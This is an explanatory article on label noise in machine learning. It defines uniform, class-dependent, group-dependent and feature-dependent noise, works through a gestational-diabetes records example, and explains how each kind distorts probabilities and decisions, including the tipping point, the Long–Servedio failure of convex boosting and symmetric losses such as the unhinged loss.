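# Uniform, class-dependent and feature-dependent label noise in machine learning, and how each biases learned predictions

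## What label noise is and how its kinds are defined

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model. To build most classifiers, a developer collects examples such as emails, scans or patient records, labels each with a class ("spam" or "not spam", "cancer" or "no cancer"), and fits a model that predicts the class of new cases. This process assumes that the labels are right, but often some are wrong because clerks mistype, diagnostic tests fail and annotators guess. The damage depends at least as much on which examples are mislabelled as on how many. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) found in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that small neural networks coped with large amounts of evenly spread error, but lost a good deal of accuracy with only 10 or 20% of labels wrong when the errors were placed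 where they did the most damage.

### A diagnosis recorded wrongly

*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compares hospital-record diagnoses of gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that appears during pregnancy, with a validated reference. The diagnosis was missing from the records for 564 of the 3,952 true cases (14.3%) and present for 771 of the 33,699 people without the condition (2.3%).

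Suppose a developer wants to predict the condition from a patient's age, weight, blood pressure and family history, which a midwife knows early in pregnancy. These are the features, x. The patient's true state is the clean label Y, and the entry in the file is the recorded label Ỹ. The two percentages are flip rates, the probabilities that a recorded label is wrong. The flip rate is ρ+ = 0.143 for patients with the condition and ρ− = 0.023 for patients without it.

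Errors can also be measured as shares of the recorded labels. Of the 4,159 patients whose file shows diabetes, 771 (18.5%) do not have it. This share is the contamination rate α of the recorded positives. The matching rate β, the share of true cases among recorded negatives, is only 1.7%. The flip rate ρ− is 2.3%, far below α, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by more than eight to one, so mislabeling a small fraction of them adds many false cases to the recorded positives. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and a correction that needs ρ− will go badly wrong if it uses α instead.

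Even perfect records would leave uncertainty about which patients develop diabetes. If 20 in every 100 patients with a given set of features develop it, the class probability η(x) at those features is 0.2. Label noise adds recording errors to this uncertainty. The recorded class probability η̃(x) is the proportion of the same patients whose files show diabetes, and a model trained on the files can learn only about η̃.

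The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The Bayes classifier, or accuracy-optimal classifier, has the lowest possible error rate. It predicts the most probable class at every x, which with two classes means predicting diabetes wherever η(x) exceeds 1/2. It still makes mistakes. Where η(x) = 0.2, for example, it predicts no diabetes and is wrong for about one patient in five.

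Computers rarely minimise the 0–1 loss directly. A tiny change to a model's parameters usually changes no prediction at all, so the loss gives no hint of which way to move. Developers therefore minimise a smooth stand-in, or surrogate loss, such as the squared, logistic or cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the class that occurred, and its average is lowest when the model's output equals the class probability. Fitted to recorded labels as if they were all correct, a practice known as noise-ignorant training, a sufficiently flexible model with enough data will thus output η̃(x), not η(x). (Some authors also use "surrogate loss" for a loss altered to cancel out label noise, which is a different idea.)

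### Four kinds of noise

The kinds of label noise differ in what the flip rate may depend on. With more than two classes, a single flip rate is not enough, because it also matters which wrong class is recorded. Describing the noise then takes a transition matrix E, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i has the recorded label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label.

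*Uniform noise* gives every label the same chance ρ of being wrong and makes every wrong class equally likely. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, describe it as flipping a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong and, if it is, rolling a fair die with one face for each wrong class to choose the replacement. For K classes, the transition matrix has 1 − ρ along the diagonal and ρ/(K − 1) everywhere else. Mistakes unrelated to the example being labelled, such as typing errors or accidental clicks on a "report spam" button, come close to this.

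*Class-dependent noise* has a flip rate that depends only on the true class. The matrix is still the same for every example, but its rows may differ. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls. Doctors may confirm the disease in patients by biopsy, which is too invasive or too expensive for the controls, so the controls get a weaker test and more of their labels are wrong. Crowdsourced image labelling also produces class-dependent noise when classes look alike, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives this as a typical source. Uniform noise is the special case in which all the diagonal entries are equal and all the off-diagonal entries are equal. Noise can therefore be class-dependent without being uniform even if every class has the same flip rate, as when a fifth of every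 class is mislabelled but the mislabelled cats always become dogs.

*Group-dependent noise* gives each group of people its own class-dependent noise. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) defines it with a pair of flip rates for each group z, one for true positives and one for true negatives. Nothing else about the person affects the chance of a flip. The paper's example is a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of a less experienced radiologist at a medical centre that mainly serves one population. An experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) creates this noise by relabelling a random 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative. That group then has ρ+ = 0.25 and ρ− = 0, and everyone else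 has zero for both. If all groups have the same pair of rates, the noise is ordinary class-dependent noise.

*Feature-dependent noise* lets the flip rate vary with the features as well as the class, so the matrix becomes a function E(x). Cases that are hard to label are the obvious source. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of a car dataset in which some sports cars look more like classic cars, and human annotators are more likely to mislabel those cars. Oyen and colleagues mention blurred images and cancer patients with contradictory biomarkers. Frénay and Verleysen add regions with sparse data, where an expert may have only a few earlier cases to judge from.

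Group-dependent noise fits this last definition most clearly when the group is one of the features, because E(x) then changes with x only through the group. If the developer has removed sex or race from the features, the flip rate at x is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how common each group is among people of that class with features x. This average still varies with x wherever the features give a clue to the group. Each kind of noise is therefore a special case of the next, from uniform to feature-dependent.

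"Instance-dependent" usually means that the flip rate may depend on both features and class, but Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use it only for noise whose rate depends on the features alone, so that positives and negatives at the same x are equally likely to flip. This narrower definition includes uniform noise but excludes class-dependent noise with unequal flip rates, and some reassuring theorems hold only under it.

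Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, considered it unsettled which kind of noise real datasets have. Later work leans towards feature-dependent noise, which seems right for any label that rests on human judgement, though most datasets probably contain a mixture. Overall error rates are little help in deciding because, as Frénay and Verleysen point out, the average rate can be close to zero even when errors are concentrated in one region of the feature space. The 14.3% and 2.3% figures for the diabetes records are averages of this sort, and would be the same whether the missing diagnoses fell at random or mostly among mild cases.

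### Older names for the same kinds

Many papers use different terms, which Frénay and Verleysen adapted from the statistics of missing data. Labels are noisy "completely at random" (NCAR) when errors depend on neither the true class nor the features, "at random" (NAR) when they depend only on the true class, and "not at random" (NNAR) when they depend on the features too. The term "at random" misleads newcomers, since error rates under NAR can differ greatly between classes.

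The abbreviations NAR and NNAR do not always mean the same thing. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses NAR for all random noise that depends on some property of the data, including its features, and reserves NNAR for errors that an adversary may choose. Diochnos acknowledges this difference and adds that no version of the three-way division is universally accepted.

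| Kind of noise | Flip rate may depend on | Frénay and Verleysen | Diochnos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | NCAR | NCAR |
| Class-dependent | true class | NAR | NAR |
| Group-dependent | true class and group | NNAR, with the group as a feature | NAR |
| Feature-dependent | true class and features | NNAR | NAR |
| Adversarial | an opponent's choice | outside the scheme | NNAR |

Medical statisticians call uniform and class-dependent noise "nondifferential" error and feature-dependent noise "differential" error. According to *GFLC* (2025), fairness researchers sometimes call group-dependent noise "instance-dependent".

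### From clean to recorded probabilities

One equation links what is true to what the records show, for all four kinds. Take the examples with features x. The proportion of them that carry the recorded label j is a sum over true classes: the proportion that truly belong to class i, times the chance that such an example carries label j. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, write this for all classes at once as

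η̃(x) = E(x)ᵀ η(x),

where η(x) and η̃(x) are lists of class probabilities and the raised T swaps the rows and columns of the matrix. Suppose three classes have clean probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and uniform noise makes 30% of labels wrong. The first class keeps 70% of its own 0.6 and gains 15% of the remaining 0.4, which comes to 0.48. The other two end at 0.315 and 0.205. The order has survived, but the gaps have shrunk.

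With two classes a single number is enough, the probability of the positive class. Recorded positives are the true positives that kept their label plus the true negatives that lost theirs:

η̃ = (1 − ρ+)η + ρ−(1 − η) = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)η + ρ−.

Menon and colleagues prove the same relation for flip rates that vary with x. When the rates are constant, the relation is a straight line, with η̃ rising from ρ− at η = 0 to 1 − ρ+ at η = 1. The slope must be positive, which is why ρ+ and ρ− are usually required to sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, the line is flat and the recorded label contains no information about the true one. If they sum to more than 1, the line slopes downwards, so the examples most likely to be truly positive are the least likely to be labelled positive. One rate can exceed 1/2 as long as the other is small enough to keep the sum below 1.

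The table applies the equation to three pairs of flip rates. The last column uses the diabetes figures and assumes they are purely class-dependent.

| Clean η | Uniform, ρ = 0.20 | ρ+ = 0.40, ρ− = 0 | Diabetes records, ρ+ = 0.143, ρ− = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

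### Three meanings of "biased"

People who say that label noise biases a model may mean any of three things, and they call for different remedies.

They may mean that the best decisions change. This happens wherever η and η̃ lie on opposite sides of 1/2, because the most accurate classifier for the recorded labels then disagrees with the most accurate one for the clean labels. Under clean labels, the best prediction for a patient with a 55% chance of diabetes is that she has it. With the flip rates of the hospital records, her recorded probability is 48%, so the best prediction for those records is that she doesn't. Uniform noise with ρ below 1/2 never changes the best decision in a two-class problem, because the line relating η̃ to η passes through the point where both are 1/2.

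Or they may mean that the probabilities change. Uniform noise does this nearly everywhere. At ρ = 0.20, for example, a true risk of 5% becomes a recorded risk of 23%. This doesn't affect someone who only wants to know the likelier class, because that stays the same. But a clinic that orders a follow-up test for anyone above a 10% risk ends up testing everybody, because the recorded risk never falls below 20%. Noise that changes the likelier class always changes the probabilities too, but it can change the probabilities alone, so a guarantee about accuracy does not cover risk estimates.

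The remaining meaning concerns the model that is actually trained. Both η̃ and the accuracy-optimal classifier describe what unlimited data and an unrestricted model could achieve. A real model has a limited form and is trained on a finite sample with a surrogate loss, so it can miss the best decisions even when the noise has not changed them. Menon and colleagues give this caveat for their results, which assume a sufficiently rich class of models.

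Wrong labels can also distort measurements of a model's performance. In the diabetes study, correcting the training labels made almost no difference to a model that predicted the condition from early-pregnancy data. Correcting the test labels raised its measured average precision, a score for how well a model ranks true cases above the rest, so errors in the test labels had made the model look worse than it was.

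## Uniform noise: why the most accurate classifier stays the same

Some errors in training data average out, most clearly in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of several unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The number with the smallest average squared distance from the readings is their mean. If the thermometer's errors average to zero, the mean of many readings is close to the true temperature.

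A regression model trained with the squared loss does the same at every x. Write ỹ for the recorded number and z for the model's prediction. Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, expand the average loss at a given x as

E[(z − ỹ)²] = z² − 2z E[ỹ] + E[ỹ²].

The expected squared loss at x, E[(z − ỹ)²], has slope 2z − 2E[ỹ] in the prediction z, so it is lowest when z equals E[ỹ], the mean of the recorded numbers at x. If each recorded number is the true y plus an error that averages zero at x, this mean is E[y|x], the same target that clean data would give. This holds even if the errors are large, or larger at some x than at others.

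Lehtinen and colleagues tested this on photographs. They trained a 30-layer network to remove grain, first with clean images as the targets and then with targets that had fresh grain. Image quality was 31.63 decibels with clean targets and 31.61 with noisy ones, a gap no bigger than the variation between training runs. The training loss did not fall with noisy targets, because no network can predict fresh grain, but the network still learned the average of the possible targets, which is the clean image. Noisy targets add variance, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training samples.

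Economists call errors "classical" when they average zero and are unrelated to the true values. According to *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), classical error in the outcome of a linear regression makes the estimates less precise but leaves them consistent, while non-classical error in the outcome biases them.

Limits on the recorded values can easily shift the average error away from zero. An overexposed photograph cuts off everything above the sensor's maximum, which removes one end of the error distribution and shifts its mean. A 0/1 label is an extreme case, since an error can only lower a 1 or raise a 0.

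### Flipped labels pull probabilities towards one half

Under uniform noise with flip rate ρ, the error Ỹ − Y averages −ρ for true positives and +ρ for true negatives. Among examples with features x, a share η are positive and 1 − η negative, so the average error is

ρ(1 − η) − ρη = ρ(1 − 2η).

Flips leave the probability η unchanged only where η = 1/2. They raise it below one half and lower it above, which pulls probabilities towards the middle. Flips are therefore never classical errors. *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) warned sociologists that errors in a binary variable always correlate negatively with the truth. A linear regression on the flipped labels multiplies every effect by 1 − 2ρ, so a feature that truly adds 10 points of risk appears to add only 6 at ρ = 0.20. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* traces the general result to Hausman,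 Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, who showed in 1998 that the distortion is proportional to the sum of the two misclassification probabilities, provided the errors are unrelated to the covariates.

*Binary classification with corrupted labels* (Lee and Barber, 2021) describes the same noise in a way that makes the pull towards one half clear. Flipping a share ρ of labels is equivalent to picking a share 2ρ at random and replacing each with a coin toss, because half of the tosses match the original label. At ρ = 0.20, 40% of the labels are coin tosses and the other 60% are true.

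The same trick works for any number of classes c. Let ε be the share of labels that are wrong, which is ρ when c = 2. Replace a random share r of the labels with a draw from all c classes, each equally likely. A draw is wrong (c − 1)/c of the time, so the share of wrong labels is ε when r = cε/(c − 1). The recorded probability of class k at x is then

η̃ₖ = (1 − r)ηₖ + r/c.

Uniform noise shrinks every class probability by the same factor, then adds the same amount, r/c, to each. The most probable class therefore stays the most probable as long as r is below 1.

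Lehtinen and colleagues found the same difference between averages and most frequent values when they replaced some of the pixels in their training images with random colours. Training with the squared loss pulled the restored images towards grey, the average of the random colours. The absolute loss, which is minimised by the median, worked while fewer than half of the pixels were random. A loss that approximately finds the mode, the most frequent value, produced little bias even with 90% of pixels random, because the right colour was still more common than any other single colour. The 0–1 loss is also minimised by the mode, so the most accurate classifier can stay the same under noise that shifts an average.

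### The order of classifiers survives too

Take any classifier with true error rate R and call its error rate on the recorded labels R̃. On the labels that were left alone, it errs at the rate R. On the random draws, every classifier errs at the rate (c − 1)/c, whatever it predicts. Adding the two parts gives

R̃ = (1 − r)R + r(c − 1)/c = ε + R(1 − cε/(c − 1)).

With two classes this is R̃ = ρ + R(1 − 2ρ), which Diochnos credits to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves the identity for c classes and any loss whose sum over all labels is constant. The 0–1 loss has a constant sum because any prediction is wrong for exactly c − 1 of the c labels. Cross-entropy does not, which is one reason training with a surrogate loss can lose the protection described here.

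Suppose there are ten classes and half of the labels are wrong. The factor in front of R is 1 − 5/9, or 0.444. A classifier with a true error of 5% then disagrees with 52.2% of the recorded labels, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 54.4%. Even a perfect classifier disagrees with 50%. All three rates are high, but they are in the right order, and the identity preserves the order of any two classifiers whenever the factor is positive. As Diochnos notes, the best classifier on a list stays the best even if every classifier on the list is poor.

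The identity holds for test labels as well as training labels, so a uniformly noisy test set still ranks models correctly if it is large enough. Anyone who knows ε can also recover the true error. In the ten-class example, a measured error of 0.522 corresponds to a true error of (0.522 − 0.5)/0.444, or 5%. However, noise cuts the gap between the two models from 5 points to 2.2 and makes each score more variable, so telling them apart with the same confidence would take about 18 times as many examples if each model had its own test sample.

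Oyen and colleagues give a different formula for accuracy on noisy test labels, which is quadratic in the noise level. At ε = 0.5 with ten non-overlapping classes, their formula gives 28% for the accuracy-optimal classifier, whereas the identity gives 50%. That 28% is the probability that two independently recorded labels for the same example agree, so it is the accuracy of a model whose predictions reproduce the noise, not of one that always predicts the most probable class.

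### The tipping point

The protection ends when the factor 1 − cε/(c − 1) reaches zero, at

ε = (c − 1)/c.

Oyen and colleagues call the noise rate at which every label is equally likely, whatever the true class, the tipping point. The recorded labels then contain no information. The tipping point is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. It rises with the number of classes because the wrong labels are spread over more of them. With a thousand classes and 99% of labels wrong, the true class still receives 1% of the labels, while each wrong class receives about 0.1%. Above the tipping point, the true class is the least likely label, and the ranking of classifiers by accuracy on the recorded labels reverses.

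Zhu and colleagues checked these values by simulation. For the two-class test, they drew 200 points from each of two overlapping clouds, flipped labels at random and fitted a logistic regression. For the ten-class test, they trained a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The table shows accuracy against clean labels, averaged over five runs.

| Share of training labels wrong | Two classes | MNIST, ten classes |
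|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 98.4% |
| 45% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 98.0% |
| 55% | 20.4% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 91.3% |
| 85% | 8.5% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

Both collapses occur at the noise levels the theory predicts. At 95% noise the MNIST network is far worse than guessing, because the true digit has only 5% of the labels and each wrong digit has 10.6%, so the network learns to favor wrong digits over the true one. Oyen and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of classes when they trained small networks on simulated data with two to ten classes.

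Accuracy also falls before the tipping point, which does not follow from the identity alone. At 45% noise, accuracy in the two-class runs ranged from 60% to 93%. The best classifier for the recorded labels was still the best for the true labels, but 400 points were too few to find it reliably.

### When the noise rate varies with the features

The most accurate classifier can stay the same even when label noise is not uniform. Zhu and colleagues call a problem "immune" to label noise if the most probable class is the same under clean and recorded labels at every input x, and they prove exactly when this happens.

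Their general theorem covers every possible data distribution, including those in which classes overlap. Immunity holds for all of them if and only if the transition matrix at each x has the same form as under uniform noise, with an error rate ε(x) below (c − 1)/c. This means the errors at x must fall evenly on the wrong classes, every true class must have the same error rate at x, and the true label must remain more likely than any particular wrong one. The error rate can vary with x. For example, 60% of the labels on blurred images and 5% of those on sharp images can be wrong, as long as the errors in each group satisfy those conditions.

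Earlier papers, including those of Ghosh and Oyen, had shown that uniform noise is sufficient for immunity. The new result is that no weaker condition guarantees immunity for every distribution, because when the top classes are nearly tied, even noise that slightly favors one wrong class can change which class is most probable. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 at some x, and a tenth of the first class is recorded as the second, with no other errors. The recorded probabilities are then 0.324, 0.376 and 0.30, so the second class becomes the most probable. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same noise would leave the first class the most probable.

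The proof applies this requirement to exact ties. If all classes are equally probable, they must stay equally probable in the recorded labels, so each class must gain as many labels as it loses. If one class is impossible and the others are tied, they stay tied only if mislabeled examples of the impossible class would be spread evenly among them. Applying the second condition to each class in turn and combining it with the first leaves only uniform noise.

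The condition is much weaker if the features always determine the class, so that classes never overlap. The probabilities of the recorded labels at x are then the row of the transition matrix for the true class, so the most accurate prediction stays the same if the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Zhu and colleagues call such a matrix "diagonally dominant", although in linear algebra the term usually requires the diagonal entry to exceed the sum of the others. For example, if cats were recorded as cats 40% of the time, as dogs 35% and as foxes 25%, the best classifier would still identify every cat correctly. Clear photographs of digits come close to having no overlap, but the classes overlap when predicting diabetes in early pregnancy.

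When the noise rate varies across examples, the most accurate classifier can stay the same while the ranking of the others changes. Suppose half of a hospital's patients come from a clinic with perfect records and half from a clinic that flips 40% of its labels at random in both classes. Model A is wrong for 10% of patients at the first clinic and none at the second, so its true error is 5%. Model B is wrong for none at the first and 20% at the second, so its true error is 10%. Model A disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels at the first clinic and 40% at the second, an average of 25%. Model B disagrees with none at the first and 44% at the second, an average of 22%, so it looks better than A despite being less accurate. A perfect model would disagree with 20% of the recorded labels, which is still the lowest of the three.

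Ghosh and colleagues bound this kind of damage. If the best available classifier has true error R, the one with the lowest error on the recorded labels has a true error of at most R/(1 − cε/(c − 1)), where ε is the highest noise rate at any x. In the hospital example, the bound is five times the best error. This is a worst case, and the bound is too loose to be useful if the noise rate in some region is close to the tipping point. If R is zero, the classifier chosen on the recorded labels also has zero true error.

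### What uniform noise costs

The first drawback of uniform noise is that it distorts the probabilities. With ten classes and half of the labels wrong, a class with a true probability of 95% has a recorded probability of 48%, and an impossible class has a recorded probability of 5.6%. Examples keep their order by risk, so a clinic could still find its hundred riskiest patients. Suppose each label is replaced, with probability r, by a random one of the c classes, which may be the true one. If r is known, subtracting r/c from each recorded probability and dividing by 1 − r restores the true values. The division also enlarges any estimation error, by a factor of 2.25 in this example.

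The other cost is data. Diochnos presents Angluin and Laird's 1988 analysis of a learner that has a finite list of N candidate rules, one of them perfect, and picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the recorded labels. The perfect rule disagrees with a share ρ of them on average. A rule with true error t disagrees with ρ + t(1 − 2ρ), so noise shrinks the gap between the two from t to t(1 − 2ρ). To avoid picking a bad rule, the learner needs estimates that are accurate to within half of this gap. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. The result is that

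m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (t²(1 − 2ρ)²)

examples are enough to find a rule with a true error below t, with probability at least 1 − δ. The table applies the formula to 1,000 rules, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Flip rate ρ | Gap in recorded error | Sufficient examples | Relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 8,500 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 3 points | 23,500 | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 1 point | 212,000 | 25 |
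| 0.45 | 0.5 points | 848,000 | 100 |

The absolute numbers are pessimistic, and Laird later proved a tighter bound in which the requirement grows with 1/t instead of 1/t². The extra data needed because of noise is harder to avoid. Zhu and colleagues define a "relative signal strength", which compares how strongly the recorded and the clean probabilities favour the most likely class. For two classes with uniform noise it equals 1 − 2ρ. They prove that, in the worst case, the error from limited data grows in inverse proportion to this number for every method that learns only from the recorded labels. This error falls with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the noise takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data.

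The penalty is smaller with more classes. With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, the factor is 1 − 4/9, or 0.556, and the data requirement rises about threefold, compared with 25-fold for two classes.

The learner doesn't have to know the noise rate ρ in advance. In Angluin and Laird's setting, the perfect rule disagrees with a share ρ of the labels on average, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample estimates ρ. Their procedure first tries 1/4 as an upper limit on ρ and accepts it if some rule's disagreement rate is clearly below that. Otherwise it draws a larger sample and tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. This works only because one of the rules is perfect. Without that assumption, a lowest disagreement rate of 30% could mean that 30% of the labels are flipped and the best rule is perfect, or that 20% are flipped and the best rule is wrong about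 one case in six.

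## Why models trained under uniform noise can still go wrong

Under uniform noise, ranking classifiers by their accuracy on the recorded labels gives the correct order if the data are unlimited. But finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard even among linear rules (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*), so no known method does this efficiently in general. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, and label noise can change how this loss ranks classifiers, even with unlimited data. Real samples are also finite, and a large network can memorise the individual wrong labels in them.

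### Four examples that defeat a convex loss

In binary classification, the label y is +1 or −1. The model gives each example a score f(x) and predicts the class with the same sign. The margin z = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the model is right and confident. Many surrogate losses are functions ℓ(z) of the margin alone.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied losses they call convex potentials. These are smooth, convex functions of the margin z that never rise as z grows, are still falling at z = 0, and approach zero for large z. Examples include the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the exponential loss behind the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. Boosting combines many weak rules into a weighted vote, which is a linear model with the weak rules' outputs as its features.

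Long and Servedio proved that for every convex potential and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a set of four examples that a linear model can classify correctly, but the linear model with the lowest average loss on the recorded labels gets two of them wrong.

All four examples are positive and have two features. The "large-margin" example is at (1, 0), the "puller" is at (γ, 5γ), and two identical "penalisers" are at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. A model that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly. The table shows the case of logistic loss with γ = 0.02 and 10% of labels flipped, so each point's recorded label is positive with probability 0.9.

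| Example | Position | Copies | Recorded probability | Output of the best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Penaliser | (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The model gives the penalisers a predicted probability below one half, so it classifies them as negative. Its error on the clean labels is 50%, the same as random guessing.

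With clean labels, the weight on the first feature could grow to 200, giving the large-margin example a score of 200 and the others a score of 4. Flipped labels prevent this, because every flipped copy of the large-margin example would then have a loss of 200. The first weight therefore settles near 2.5 and adds only 0.05 to the scores of the other three examples. Any further confidence has to come from the second feature, which raises the puller's score by five units for every unit it takes from each penaliser. The average loss keeps falling as the second weight grows, even after the penalisers are misclassified. It ends at 0.561, whereas a linear model that classifies all four examples correctly cannot go below 0.574.

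The theorem holds at any noise level only because γ may depend on the loss and the flip rate. If γ is 0.1 instead of 0.02, a classifier trained with the logistic loss labels all four examples correctly at the same 10% noise. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex potentials can tolerate noise rates that are small relative to γ.

The failure also occurs with more examples. Long and Servedio generated 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features, in which a majority vote of the features always gives the true label. They then flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran three boosting algorithms for 100 rounds each. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The majority vote disagrees with only about 10% of the recorded labels, so all three did far worse than a rule they could have found. An experiment in *A more robust boosting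 algorithm* (2009) shows why LogitBoost fails. Mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers carried large weights in training, while each penaliser carried little.

Two standard remedies for overfitting are to stop boosting after a fixed number of rounds and to limit the total size of the weights. Long and Servedio prove that, in the worst case, either can still leave half the examples misclassified, whatever number or limit is chosen in advance. When γ is tiny, a limit on the weights keeps all scores close to zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line. Raising the score of an example the model already gets right then reduces the loss about as much as correcting one it gets wrong.

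### Why a richer model escapes

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) shows that the linear model is the decisive factor in this failure. Papers citing the theorem had for years blamed convex losses or the boosting procedure. The paper proves that the failure extends to losses that treat the two classes differently, some of which can push the error above 50%. It also introduces a boosting algorithm that follows the same general recipe but can train many kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, this algorithm can fail when it trains a linear model, but it learns the accuracy-optimal classifier at every noise level below one half when it trains decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

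In the four-example problem, a decision tree can set its output separately at each of the three positions. It outputs 0.9 everywhere, for an average loss of 0.325, and every prediction is right. Long and Servedio gave this explanation in 2010. Their linear model has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas an unrestricted model can give every error the same loss by predicting with the same confidence everywhere.

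The same reasoning covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. With a sufficiently flexible network and enough data, uniform noise below the tipping point distorts the predicted probabilities but not the decisions. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson state more generally that, with two classes and an unrestricted model, uniform noise does not harm the decisions under any loss whose minimiser makes accuracy-optimal decisions on clean data. They add that richer models need more examples, so this protection requires more data.

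### Losses whose two sides add up to a constant

A different way out keeps the restricted model and changes the loss. With flip rate ρ, an example with margin z has the loss ℓ(z) with probability 1 − ρ and ℓ(−z) with probability ρ. Its expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(z) + ρ[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K, the last term is ρK for every example and every model. The expected noisy loss is then (1 − 2ρ) times the clean loss, plus ρK. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how models rank, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. This holds for any kind of model. Losses that meet this condition are called symmetric, and the simplest is the 0–1 loss.

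For other losses, the term in square brackets acts as a penalty, as Lee and Barber observe. Under the logistic loss it is 1.39 at a score of 0 and 5.01 at a score of 5 or −5, so flipped labels penalize confident predictions of either class. This penalty keeps the first weight smaller in the four-example problem. It can also help when the classes are perfectly separable. Logistic regression on clean labels then has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss, but Lee and Barber show that a few flipped labels keep the weights finite. Their bound suggests that the best share of flipped labels shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

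The table draws on a comparison in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019). The last column shows whether the score that minimises the loss determines the class probability.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Constant sum | Convex | Gives probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 if z < 0, otherwise 0 | yes | no | no |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | no | yes | yes |
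| Squared | (1 − z)² | no | yes | yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | no | yes | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + eᶻ) | yes | no | no |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | yes | yes | no |

A symmetric loss drives the score to the same extreme for a patient with a 51% risk as for one with a 99% risk. This protects the classification decision from uniform noise, but the score can't be used to estimate a patient's risk.

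A symmetric loss, one satisfying ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z), can be convex only if it is a straight line, because the symmetry makes any convex ℓ concave as well. A sloping line eventually goes below zero, so no useful convex symmetric loss can stay non-negative. Van Rooyen and colleagues accepted the negative values and proposed 1 − z, which they named the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it never levels off.

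When the size of the weights is limited, the linear model that minimizes the unhinged loss has weights proportional to the average of y·x, the label times the features. Uniform noise multiplies this average by 1 − 2ρ, which changes its length but not its direction, so every prediction stays the same.

This kind of robustness only means that a model does no worse when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) construct a dataset on which the unhinged loss reaches 50% error without any noise. A quarter of its examples lie at (1, 0), a quarter very near (0, 1) and half near the origin at (γ, −2γ), all labelled positive. A linear model can classify them all correctly. At γ = 0.05, however, averaging the examples gives weights of about 0.29 and 0.20, and the half near the origin gets a slightly negative score. The two distant groups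 outweigh it because the unhinged loss keeps rewarding higher scores for examples that are already classified correctly. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, where it behaves much like naive Bayes, a simple classifier.

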